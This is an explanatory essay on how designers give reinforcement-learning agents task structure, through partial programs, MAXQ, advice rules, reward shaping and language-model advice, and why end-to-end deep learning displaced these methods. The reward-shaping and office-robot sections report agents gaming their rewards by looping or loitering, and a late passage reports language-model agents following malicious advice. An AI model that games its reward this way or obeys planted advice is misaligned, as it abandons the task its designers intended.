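# Designer-Supplied Task Structure for Learning Agents, from Partial Programs to Reward Machines and Language-Model Plans

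## Reinforcement learning and partial programs

Designer-supplied structure is knowledge a person gives an agent about how a task divides into parts, so that the agent does not have to learn it. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. It may steer a simulated taxi, a robot or a game character, or it may be a language model with access to a computer. Designers usually know a good deal about the task in advance, for instance that a mail robot has to collect a letter before it can deliver it. They have written such knowledge down as programs with gaps in them, rules of advice, lists of subtasks, small automata that output rewards, planning rules and, more recently, workflows around language models.

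These forms of task structure differ in who supplies them, where they enter the agent, and whether the agent can depart from them when the designer has made a mistake. Much of the groundwork comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The usual mathematical model of this interaction is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for the rewards. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history.

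A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from now on:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In tasks that are sure to end, γ can be 1.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) uses a small taxi task as an example. The taxi drives on a 5 by 5 grid with four marked squares. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to a marked square, possibly the same one. The taxi has six actions: a move in each compass direction, Pickup and Putdown. It loses 1 point for every action, gains 20 for a delivery, and loses 10 for an illegal Pickup or Putdown. The task has 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states, because the taxi can be on any of 25 squares,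 the passenger can be at any of the four marked squares or in the taxi, and there are four destinations.

Many learning methods estimate a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy needs nothing else, since it can pick the action with the highest value in every state. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and corrects an entry after every step:

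Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the old estimate.

Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 1 and every table entry starts at zero. The taxi is at the destination with the passenger aboard and tries Putdown. The reward is 20 − 1 = 19 and the episode ends, so the entry for Putdown becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 19 = 9.5. The move that brought the taxi onto this square was updated one step earlier, when the entry for Putdown was still zero, so its own entry is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. When the taxi makes the same move in a later episode, that entry rises to 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1 + 9.5) = 4. The entry for the move before it doesn't reflect the reward until yet another episode. Because the reward's effect spreads backward along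 the path this slowly, long tasks take many episodes to learn.

All this assumes that the taxi completes a delivery by chance. Early on it acts more or less at random, which works badly when the reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives rarely, often only at the end. Suppose a household robot earns a reward only after it fetches a key, unlocks a cupboard, takes out a cup, fills it and sets it on the table. Suppose also that once the earlier steps are done, random movement completes the next one before time runs out in one attempt out of ten. (This figure is invented, and higher than is realistic.) The robot then completes all five steps in about one episode out of 100,000. In the rest, every reward is zero, and every update averages zeros with zeros. If a designer writes down the five steps, and something can detect when each is complete, the task becomes five problems that random movement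 solves one time in ten.

### Options

A longer action is the smallest structure a designer can add. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a temporally extended action with three components: an initiation set of states where it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The paper's example is an option for opening a door. It can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. An ordinary action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose between moving one square and crossing a building just as it would between two ordinary actions.

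Options take varying amounts of time, so the agent faces a semi-Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process whose actions may last several steps. This hardly changes the mathematics. If an option runs for k steps, the learner sums the discounted rewards it collected on the way and multiplies the value of the state where the option ended by γᵏ instead of γ.

In the simplest use of options, a person writes the whole policy inside each option, and the agent learns only when to call each one. If the agent can also choose single-step actions, it can ignore the options and still converge to the best policy. However, Dietterich pointed out that it is then hard to prove anything about how much the options speed up learning, and that they may even slow it down.

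### A partial program for the taxi

A partial program goes further than a menu of options. It is a program for the agent with some decisions left open for learning to fill, and each place where the learner decides what happens next is a choice point. Dietterich's division of the taxi task into subtasks comes to something like this:

```
root:
    until the passenger has arrived:
        CHOOSE get or put                        # choice point 1

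get:
    until the passenger is in the taxi:
        CHOOSE navigate(source) or Pickup        # choice point 2

put:
    until the passenger is at the destination:
        CHOOSE navigate(destination) or Putdown  # choice point 3

navigate(target):
    until the taxi is at the target:
        CHOOSE North, South, East or West        # choice point 4
```

Choice point 1 leaves the learner nothing to decide, because `get` can run only while the passenger is outside the taxi and `put` only while she is inside. At the other three, the learner has to find out that Pickup works only at the passenger's square and which way to drive around the walls. It will never try Pickup halfway through a drive or try to put down a passenger it has not collected. A flat learner, which has no hierarchy, loses 10 points for each such mistake until it learns to avoid them.

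A designer who knows more can leave fewer choices to the learner. Replacing choice points 2 and 3 with the fixed orders "navigate, then Pickup" and "navigate, then Putdown" leaves only the driving to learn. For a harder task, the designer can add choice points. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) uses a taxi with several waiting passengers who pay different amounts. The program fixes the order of driving, pickup and dropoff but leaves open which passenger to serve next.

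Ordinary learning methods can fill these gaps because a Markov decision process combined with a partial program gives a semi-Markov decision process, in which everything between two choice points counts as one long action. Russell (2012), in a keynote at a planning conference, traced this basic theorem of the field to Forestier and Varaiya in 1978 and to his own work with Ronald Parr twenty years later. The new process is defined over what Marthi and colleagues call joint states, taken at choice points. A joint state combines the state of the environment with the line the program has reached and the routines waiting to resume, since the decision may depend on all of these. In practice the agent runs the program, adds up the discounted reward since the last choice point, and makes one Q-learning update when it reaches the next.

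### Machines, task graphs and Lisp

Three formalisms for partial programs came out between 1998 and 2002. They differ mainly in what the designer has to write.

In a hierarchy of abstract machines, or HAM, the designer writes finite-state machines that constrain what the agent can do. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, allowed four kinds of machine state, which perform an action, call another machine as a subroutine, make a choice, or stop and return control to the caller. The constraint can be as loose as "repeatedly choose right or down", or tight enough to leave nothing to learn. Because a machine has internal states, it can also carry out a fixed sequence of steps, such as one step back and then five steps sideways, regardless of what happens in the world meanwhile.

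In MAXQ, Dietterich's method, the designer supplies goals instead of procedures. For each subtask, the designer specifies when it ends, which actions or other subtasks it may call, and a pseudo-reward, an artificial reward based on how desirable each way of ending is. The subtasks and actions form a task graph, with the whole job at the top and single actions at the bottom, and the learner works out a policy for every node.

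The task graph also splits up the Q-function. For a subtask i that calls a child a in state s,

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

where V is the expected reward while the child runs and C is the expected reward for finishing i afterwards. Suppose the taxi is one square south of a passenger whose destination is seven squares from where she stands. The value of this state is a sum along the path through the graph: −1 for the move north, 0 to complete `navigate`, −1 for the Pickup that completes `get`, and +12 to complete the job (20 for the delivery, less seven moves and a Putdown). The total is 10.

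Splitting the sum helps because each term depends on only a few facts. The expected reward for driving to a marked square doesn't depend on the passenger's destination or whether she is in the car. Leaving out such irrelevant facts is called state abstraction, and Dietterich identified five conditions under which it is safe. For the taxi, the number of values the learner must store is as follows.

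| Part of the program | Without state abstraction | With state abstraction | What the learner still has to distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of the six basic actions | 3,000 | 8 | whether a Pickup or Putdown is legal |
| `navigate` | 8,000 | 400 | taxi's square and target |
| `get` | 1,000 | 104 | taxi's square and passenger's square |
| `put` | 1,000 | 104 | taxi's square and destination |
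| `root` | 1,000 | 16 | passenger's square and destination |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 | |

A flat Q-learner needs 500 × 6 = 3,000 values. The hierarchy alone makes the table more than four times larger. Adding the abstraction, which a flat Q-learner cannot use, reduces the table to about a fifth of the flat size.

The third formalism grew out of HAMs, whose state machines are tedious to wire up by hand. *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell) shows this with an office robot that delivers mail, patrols for occasional extra rewards, recharges its battery and cleans its camera lens when the lens gets dirty. In the plain HAM language, the designer must insert the lens check after every state of every machine. Andre and Russell added parameters, memory variables, interrupts and aborts, so that one interrupt at the top covers the lens and one routine covers all directions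 of travel. This reduced the program from 63 machines to 9. The learner's table has 15,800 values with either program, compared with 307,200 for flat Q-learning. The next step was to replace the machines with a full programming language. ALisp is essentially Lisp with added statements for choice, and *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2002) applies it to two variants of the taxi task.

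### How much faster

The best-known measurement comes from Parr and Russell's maze, which has about 3,600 states arranged in hallways and intersections with obstacles. One move in five accidentally takes the agent sideways. Their HAM has three levels. The top level chooses a direction at each intersection. When the agent meets an obstacle, the middle level chooses among four strategies, two that back away from it and two that follow its wall. The bottom level carries out the chosen strategy and involves no learning.

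Learning with the HAM reached a good policy after 270,000 iterations. Plain Q-learning needed 9,000,000 to match it, and after 20,000,000 it still had not reached the HAM learner's eventual performance. The HAM also saved time when the agent knew the maze in advance and only had to compute a policy. This took 4,544 seconds without the HAM and 185 seconds with it, plus 866 seconds to combine the maze with the machines.

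The 33-fold speed-up is large, but it comes from one maze and a designer who already knew how to get around an obstacle. The HAM also assumes sonar that detects walls and the ends of hallways. Parr and Russell acknowledged that the speed-up reflects the knowledge they had put in. When Dietterich rewrote their machines as a MAXQ graph, he could not express all of them, because a MAXQ subtask has no internal memory and cannot count steps. His version still learned about ten times faster than flat Q-learning. The gain most likely came from exploration, with the agent wasting less time on pointless moves. It cannot have come from a smaller table, because his version stored 52,043 values and the flat learner stored fewer than 16,704.

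The gain was much smaller on the taxi task. Dietterich made the task harder by sending one move in five in the wrong direction and giving the passenger a 0.3 probability of changing her destination just after the taxi sets off. MAXQ with state abstraction took about 40,000 steps to reach the best policy its hierarchy allows, and flat Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach that level. MAXQ without state abstraction started out better than the flat learner but took longer to converge, so the hierarchy sped up convergence on this task only when combined with state abstraction.

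### What the program rules out

On the fickle taxi task, flat Q-learning caught up with MAXQ and then found a better policy. If the passenger changes the destination while MAXQ's taxi is executing `navigate(destination)`, the program requires the taxi to reach the old destination before it can respond. The flat learner turns around immediately. More training would not have closed the gap, because the program does not permit the better policy.

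A learner with a partial program can at best find the hierarchically optimal policy, which is the one with the highest return among all policies consistent with the program. If the designer has ruled out the best policy overall, the learner will never find it. HAM learning provably converges to the hierarchically optimal policy.

MAXQ finds a recursively optimal policy, a weaker form of optimality in which each subtask's policy is optimal given the policies of its children. Dietterich's illustration has two rooms joined by an upper and a lower door, with the goal in the right-hand room, two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The subtask "leave the left room" gives the same reward for either door, so a robot slightly closer to the lower door takes it, saves a move or so, and then needs four extra moves on the other side. The hierarchy allows the better route, but the subtask's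 reward doesn't favor it. The designer could fix this by setting the pseudo-rewards of the upper and lower doors to −2 and −6, but finding those values already requires solving a good part of the problem.

Recursive optimality is still useful because an agent that learns a subtask without considering what happens afterwards can leave out many other facts too, and it can reuse the subtask whenever it needs to leave that room. A HAM learner will pick the right door, but its exit routine must in general depend on where the goal is, and the learner has to learn separate values for each goal.

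ALisp was an attempt to let the learner drop irrelevant facts without giving up hierarchical optimality. Its Q-function has a third term for the reward after the current routine ends, and Andre and Russell found conditions under which the learner can still do both. The third term is hard to learn because it covers the whole rest of the task, so Marthi and colleagues had the calling routine pass down a summary of how much each possible end state is worth. In their taxi task, the driving routine doesn't need this information because it always ends at its target, whatever route it takes. The choice of passenger does need it, because that choice determines where the taxi ends up. Their recursively optimal learner did slightly worse because it didn't account for this and too often took generous passengers to remote corners of the map.

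The agent can also learn within the hierarchy and then stop committing to its subtasks. Dietterich's agent began by running every subtask to its end. Over the first 50 trials, he reduced the number of steps it had to commit to from 500 to 1. From then on, it searched the whole task graph for the best next action at every step. On the fickle taxi task, this recovered the best policy overall with almost no extra exploration. In a navigation maze, it helped, but the agent still needed about one more move per trip than flat Q-learning.

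An agent can follow its program exactly and still surprise the person who wrote it. Andre and Russell wrote their program assuming that the office robot would patrol until mail arrived. But waiting in the mail room brought more reward, and the robot learned to wait there by using the navigation routine, whose choices they had left open, to stay in place instead of going to its assigned destination. When they changed the program to forbid loitering, the robot patrolled as intended but received less reward. A routine constrains the agent only through the choices its code removes, whatever the routine is called. Andre and Russell suggested treating this as debugging, in which the designer looks at what the agent learned and edits the program accordingly.

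### Where structure can enter an agent

Partial programs restrict the policy by ruling out some behaviours before learning starts. They became less popular when deep learning became dominant after 2013. MAXQ also builds the designer's knowledge into the value function: the designer specifies which sums of reward the agent estimates and which state variables each estimate can ignore. A mistake in these choices distorts the agent's estimates even where the program allows the right action.

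A designer can instead change the reward, giving the agent a bonus for reaching subgoals. This forbids nothing, so the agent can depart from the suggested route whenever another earns more reward. A carelessly chosen bonus can change which policy is best, but potential-based shaping, a restricted way of rewarding progress, avoids this.

Designers can also build structure into a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of steps before the agent acts. Parr and Russell were inspired by planners that use a hand-written library to break large activities into smaller ones. According to them, these planners could produce plans tens of thousands of steps long, compared with tens of steps for planners without a library.

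Agents built on language models give the designer two more places to specify task structure. One is the prompt, where the designer can describe the steps of a task, though the model may depart from them. The other is ordinary control code that determines when to call the model and what to do with its output, and the model cannot skip a step that the code enforces.

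## Giving a learner advice as rules

A partial program permanently constrains the learner. Dietterich's taxi, for example, has to finish its drive to the old destination however long it trains. With advice, the designer states which action looks good in which situations, and the agent starts out inclined to act that way. Later rewards can confirm, adjust or overturn the advice, so the designer can't count on the agent to keep following it.

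### Rules inside a neural network

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let a person advise an agent while it was learning. The agent estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. The network takes in sensor readings, passes them through a layer of hidden units, and outputs one Q-value for each action. Each unit switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and training adjusts the weights. The person watches the agent play and, when she sees something it could do better, writes an instruction in a small programming language.

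Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of course slides on an earlier version of the system, gives two sample instructions. In plainer notation they are:

```
IF      an enemy is near in the west AND an obstacle is near in the north
THEN    move east, then move north

WHEN    surrounded AND pushing east is OK AND an enemy is near
REPEAT  push east, then move east
UNTIL   pushing east is not OK OR no longer surrounded
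```

A compiler translates terms like "near" into conditions on the sensor inputs, then adds hidden units that test those conditions. Adding units this way comes from earlier work on knowledge-based neural networks, whose layout mirrors a set of written rules. As an illustration, suppose each of the two conditions in the first instruction sends 1 when true and 0 when false, through a weight of 4, to a new unit with a threshold of 6. One true condition gives 4 and two give 8, so the unit switches on only when both hold. A positive weight from this unit to the MoveEast output then raises the Q-value of moving east in exactly those situations.

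The second half of the instruction needs memory. Another new unit records that the plan has started, and its previous value and the agent's previous action become extra inputs to the network. If the plan had started and the last action was a move east, a further unit raises the Q-value of moving north. Loops work the same way, with units that track the position in the loop until the stopping condition holds.

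After that, the advice consists of ordinary weights, which Q-learning keeps adjusting with the rest. If moving east in that situation keeps turning out badly, the updates reduce the weight to MoveEast, and the advice has less influence. Updates can also change the weights leading into the unit, which changes when the rule applies.

The test was a video game with enemies, obstacles and rewards to collect. The agent could move or push in four directions, or do nothing. It saw its surroundings as sectors, with a number for how much of each sector each type of object filled. Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, trained agents for 1,000 episodes, gave them one piece of advice and trained them for 2,000 more. The baseline agents trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. Nandivada lists the results:

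| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Total reward rose by 30% to 52%, and all the gains were statistically significant. The other columns show that the content of the advice also mattered. Advice about eliminating enemies nearly tripled captures, and advice about being surrounded kept the agent alive longest.

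In a second experiment, the agents received the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000, and converged to the same level of reward each time. An observer can therefore wait to see what the agent gets wrong before writing advice. The 1996 experiments also showed that a second piece of advice can bring further gains, and that the method beat a naive technique for using advice.

### Rules as soft constraints

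In the network, nothing states how much the advice should count against experience. A later method put a number on it. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, replaced the network with one linear function for each action a,

Qₐ(x) = wₐ·x + bₐ

where x is a list of numbers describing the state. Kernel regression can also fit curved functions, but their experiments used the linear form and got the necessary bends by cutting each feature into overlapping intervals. Every 100 games, the program chose all the weights afresh. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, summarize the quantity it minimizes as

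model size + C × data misfit + µ × advice misfit

Model size is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalizing it keeps the functions simple. Data misfit measures how far the Q-values are from those estimated from actual games, and advice misfit measures how badly the Q-values violate the rules. The advice is a soft constraint, so the learner may violate it but is penalized for doing so.

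An earlier version of the method took rules such as "if you are within 15 metres of the goal and the shooting angle is at least 25 degrees, the Q-value of shooting is at least 1". Few soccer coaches would know what Q-value to specify. The 2005 version instead let the designer say that shooting is preferable to passing in those states, meaning that the Q-value of the preferred action p exceeds that of the other action n by at least a margin β.

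Such a rule covers infinitely many states, and the solver can't check them one at a time. It doesn't need to, because the functions are linear. Write the conditions of the rule as Bx ≤ d, with one row for each condition. The rule holds in every state that meets them if there is a list u of non-negative numbers such that

Bᵀu + wₚ − wₙ = 0  and  bₚ − bₙ − dᵀu ≥ β

To see why, take any x with Bx ≤ d. The first condition gives (wₚ − wₙ)·x = −uᵀBx, which is at least −uᵀd. Adding bₚ − bₙ gives Qₚ(x) − Qₙ(x) ≥ bₚ − bₙ − dᵀu, which is at least β by the second condition. The solver solves for u along with the weights. It may violate either condition, and the size of the violation is the advice misfit.

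The penalty µ also falls with experience. Maclin and colleagues multiplied it by e^(−games/2500), which reduced it to 37% of its initial value after 2,500 games and to less than a twenty-thousandth after 25,000.

They tested this on BreakAway, a small game in the RoboCup soccer simulator in which two attackers have ten seconds to score against a goalkeeper. A goal earns 2 points, a missed shot 0, and losing the ball or running out of time −1. Attackers that choose actions at random score in fewer than 3% of games. One learner got no advice, one got six rules about Q-values, and one got two preference rules, about when to shoot and when to pass. After 25,000 games, the learner with preference rules was earning significantly more reward than either of the others, over ten runs. The rules had almost no direct weight by then, so they probably helped by leading the learner to play better games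 earlier.

Torrey and colleagues tested the effect of wrong rules. A program extracted most of their advice for a new game, BreakAway, from games the agent had already learned to play. It took rules about when to pass from KeepAway, in which a team tries to hold on to the ball, and a person added rules about shooting and moving toward the goal. The researchers then reversed the inequalities in the human rules, so the advice was to pass backwards, shoot from far away at a narrow angle, and move when close to the goal. Over 25 runs, the speed-up from advice disappeared, but the agent learned no worse than one with no advice. Torrey and colleagues concluded that users don't need to worry about giving perfect advice. That goes a little beyond what this experiment shows, since the extracted passing rules were still in place and could have made up for some of the damage.

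### Advice in English

Only someone who knows the formal language can write any of these rules. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) wanted people to be able to advise a soccer-playing agent in ordinary English. They worked on the two halves of the problem separately.

For the language half, they took 500 instructions that teams had written in CLang, the formal language of RoboCup's coaching competition, and wrote an English version of each. A program learned from these pairs a set of rules for translating English phrases into CLang. One rule turns "player 2 has the ball" into a formal condition, another turns "pass to player 10" into an action, and a third joins the two into an instruction. The program translated about a third of the sentences it had not seen completely correctly, and got most of the rest mostly right.

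For the learning half, the researchers wrote four pieces of advice about KeepAway directly in CLang. Whenever a rule applied, a separate advice unit added 2.0 to the value of a recommended action or subtracted 2.0 from the value of a discouraged one. The unit never changed, but learning could shift the rest of the value in the opposite direction until it cancelled the advice.

Advice to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres helped consistently, and so did advice to pass to a teammate in an empty quarter of the field. Advice to pass when the lane was clear helped less, and advice against passing along the edge brought no consistent benefit. Each test had only five runs. Even the good advice improved play without making the agent learn faster, which surprised the researchers. Combining rules usually worked less well than using one alone, possibly because two rules that recommend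 different actions cancel each other out.

### Advice through the reward

A designer can give the agent extra reward for behavior she thinks is sensible, without changing the value function directly. Researchers call this reward shaping. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm tried it with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded progress toward the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

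For example, suppose the designer of the taxi task from the previous section adds 3 points for every move that brings the taxi closer to the passenger. Driving around a block of four squares takes two moves toward her and two away. The taxi loses 4 points for the moves and gains 6 in bonuses, so each lap earns 2 points. A delivery earns 20 points but ends the episode, so with no discounting, the taxi does best to circle forever.

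The mistake is that the designer pays for approaching and charges nothing for retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several known failures of shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. In the form they proposed, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

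F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With Φ equal to −3 times the distance to the passenger and γ = 1, the taxi still gets 3 points for each move closer, but it now loses 3 for each move away. The bonuses over a lap of the block add up to zero, so the taxi loses 4 points per lap, as it did before shaping.

The general proof is a telescoping sum. Take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted bonuses:

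[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂), and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after n steps only −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains. If the task goes on forever with γ below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term goes to zero. If the task ends, the designer makes the last term zero by setting the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

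This guarantee covers what the agent should eventually learn, and a badly chosen potential can still slow it down. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this easy to see. He compared a learner that receives the bonuses with one that doesn't, but whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s) in every state. For the first learner, Q-learning's correction after a step is proportional to

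r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner gets the same correction, because its Q-values already contain Φ(s′) and Φ(s). The two tables therefore differ by Φ(s) throughout training. The learners also behave identically under most ways of choosing actions. So potential-based shaping is equivalent to an initial guess at the Q-values, which the learner then corrects from experience. The guess can come from a person's sense of distance, a list of subgoals, or an automaton that tracks progress on the task.

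Advice is often about actions, though, and a simple bonus can then penalize the agent for following it. Suppose the designer gives a recommended action a potential of 1 and all others 0. An agent that follows the recommendation and then does something else receives γ × 0 − 1 = −1. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan fixed this by letting the potential depend on the action as well, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The bonuses now add up to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to the learned values before it compares actions. The advice unit that Kuhlmann and colleagues used works in much the same way, with potentials of 2 and −2.

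### When a language model gives the advice

Language models now do much of the observer's job. They can suggest actions or subgoals in plain words and write rules in a formal language. Their advice is often wrong, so it is more important that the learner can overrule it.

Many systems don't let the agent depart from the advice it is given. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for treating a language model's suggestions as hard constraints, which work only if the suggestions are consistently accurate. It proposes adding the suggestions to the agent's observations instead, so that the agent learns from reward how far to rely on them, much as it does with any other sensor reading.

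Another option is to filter the advice. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gate that decides when to query the model and whether to follow its answer. Querying whenever the agent is unsure would waste calls, because an unfamiliar state may need no advice if every plausible estimate of the Q-values leads to the same action. Even in a familiar state, a small change in the estimates may reverse the choice. The gate therefore estimates, before each call, how much an answer could improve the decision.

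*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) examines bad advice written by language models. In a small grid world where the agent must unlock a door and pick up an object, some rules made the agent alternate between the same few actions, and others made it move around the room in a closed loop. The cause was hard to isolate because many rules interacted.

To measure the effect on learning, the researchers wrote three sets of rules by hand that imitated the range of quality they had seen, and used them to give learners a head start. The worst set was based only on the square ahead and ignored what the agent was carrying, so an agent following it might try the door before fetching the key. On the two simpler tasks, crossing an empty room and unlocking a door, learners given any of the three sets reached similar returns within a million steps. The quality of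 the advice mainly affected early training.

A language model can also receive advice, and it may not have a long series of rewards from which to learn that a suggestion was bad. *Under the Influence* (2026) gave helpful or malicious advice to language-model agents that could do their tasks well unaided. With malicious advice, Claude Opus 4.8's performance fell by 10% on merging code and by 75% on navigating the web. Yet in measurements of how the models valued the advised actions, every model on average rated the malicious ones below zero and the helpful ones above zero.

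## Why end-to-end deep learning displaced hand-written hierarchies after 2013

Someone had to study the taxi task before writing a partial program for it, and study soccer before writing advice about when to shoot. End-to-end learning skips this step by training one neural network to go from raw input to action, with no hand-written parts in between. After 2013, it drew most researchers away from hand-written hierarchies for several separate reasons. These reasons don't prove that task structure is useless, and the first end-to-end agents scored zero on one well-known video game.

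### One network for dozens of games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. The network took in the last four screen images, in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels, and output one Q-value for each joystick action. It was convolutional, so it slid the same small filters across the whole image and could pick out a shape wherever it appeared. It learned by a version of Q-learning, as Maclin and Shavlik's advice-taking network had. The researchers called their network a deep Q-network, or DQN.

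In earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks, the value estimates had sometimes diverged instead of settling, partly because successive screens are almost identical and the network trained on long runs of similar examples. DQN stores its recent experience, up to a million frames, and trains on random samples of it, a technique called experience replay.

DQN had no information about any particular game beyond the screen, the score, the end of an episode and the list of possible actions. The network design and training settings were the same for all seven games. Some games award points by the thousand and others one at a time, so the researchers counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1 during training to make the same settings usable across games. DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human on three. *From Pixels to Actions*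 (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes a larger test two years later, in which DQN beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 games and reached over 75% of a professional player's score on more than half of the 49.

The Atari benchmark changed what researchers counted as a good result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the goal as a single algorithm, with fixed settings, that learns each game separately from the screen alone, and notes that the games differ too much for anyone to succeed by tuning. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied the same test to 57 games. A designer using partial programs would have had to write 57 of them, and the scores would have reflected the designer's knowledge of the games as much as the quality of the learner. Parr and Russell's 33-fold speed-up in a maze was weaker evidence by this standard,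 because it did not show how well their method would work on other tasks.

The learning procedure was general, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on one game could not play another well.

### Pixels have no named parts

The taxi program and Dietterich's state abstraction both assume that the state is a list of named variables. The program contains tests such as "until the passenger is in the taxi", and the abstraction saves memory by leaving out variables such as the destination. DQN's input is 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values, none of which represents whether the player has the key. A designer who wants to write "until the player has the key" must first build a detector that works this out from the pixels.

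Before DQN, most successful systems that learned from images or sound applied a linear function to hand-crafted features, and Mnih and colleagues noted that their performance depended heavily on the quality of those features. Another approach was to compress the images first and run Q-learning on the compressed version, but the compression did not take into account which details matter for play. DQN trains its filters on the same errors as its Q-values, so the filters can come to respond to whatever separates good actions from bad ones.

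This obstacle can't be the whole explanation, because hierarchies did not come back when named facts were available. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) described OpenAI Five, an agent for a strategy game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. At each step the agent read about 16,000 values, including the health and position of every visible unit. It did not use pixels because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation required. A designer could have written subtasks in terms of those values, but OpenAI left nearly all of the play to one large network, which made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game without any options or subroutines above it.

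### Cheap experience

The main argument for a hierarchy had been sample efficiency, but simulators made samples quick to generate. The 2013 agents trained on 10 million frames per game. By 2015 the usual number was 200 million. That is 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, but one graphics processor could run it in about a week.

At that rate, if an iteration in Parr and Russell's maze took as long as a frame of Atari, the nine million iterations that plain Q-learning needed would take under eight hours, and the 270,000 needed with their hand-written machines would take about 14 minutes. The ratio is still 33 to 1, but a person could easily spend more than eight hours writing and debugging the machines.

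The amount of training experience kept growing. A 2018 Atari experiment used about 2 billion frames per run, and OpenAI Five learned from batches of roughly 2 million frames every two seconds for ten months. This growth doesn't help physical robots, which collect experience in real time and can break, so sample efficiency matters as much for them as it did in 1998.

### Go without human games

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. It had begun by learning to imitate moves from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the rules and started from random play against itself. A network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead. The network then trained to predict the moves the search had selected and the eventual winner, which made the next round of search stronger. AlphaGo Zero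 beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero then learned chess and shogi by the same method.

Many people took AlphaGo Zero's win over an earlier AlphaGo as proof that human knowledge had been holding the program back. The match doesn't quite prove that, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. The match is also only indirect evidence about hierarchies, because no version of AlphaGo had one. DeepMind removed examples of good play and hand-chosen board features, but kept the search and the rules, which amount to a perfect simulator.

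### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a general argument from results like these. He was one of the inventors of options, so he was criticizing a line of work he had contributed to.

His argument starts from the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed. If it were, human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system, so they build it in, and in the short term it helps. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and search and learning are the general methods that can use it. Systems full of human knowledge are harder to scale up, and building them takes time away from work on general methods. The knowledge-based systems therefore level off, and simpler ones overtake them.

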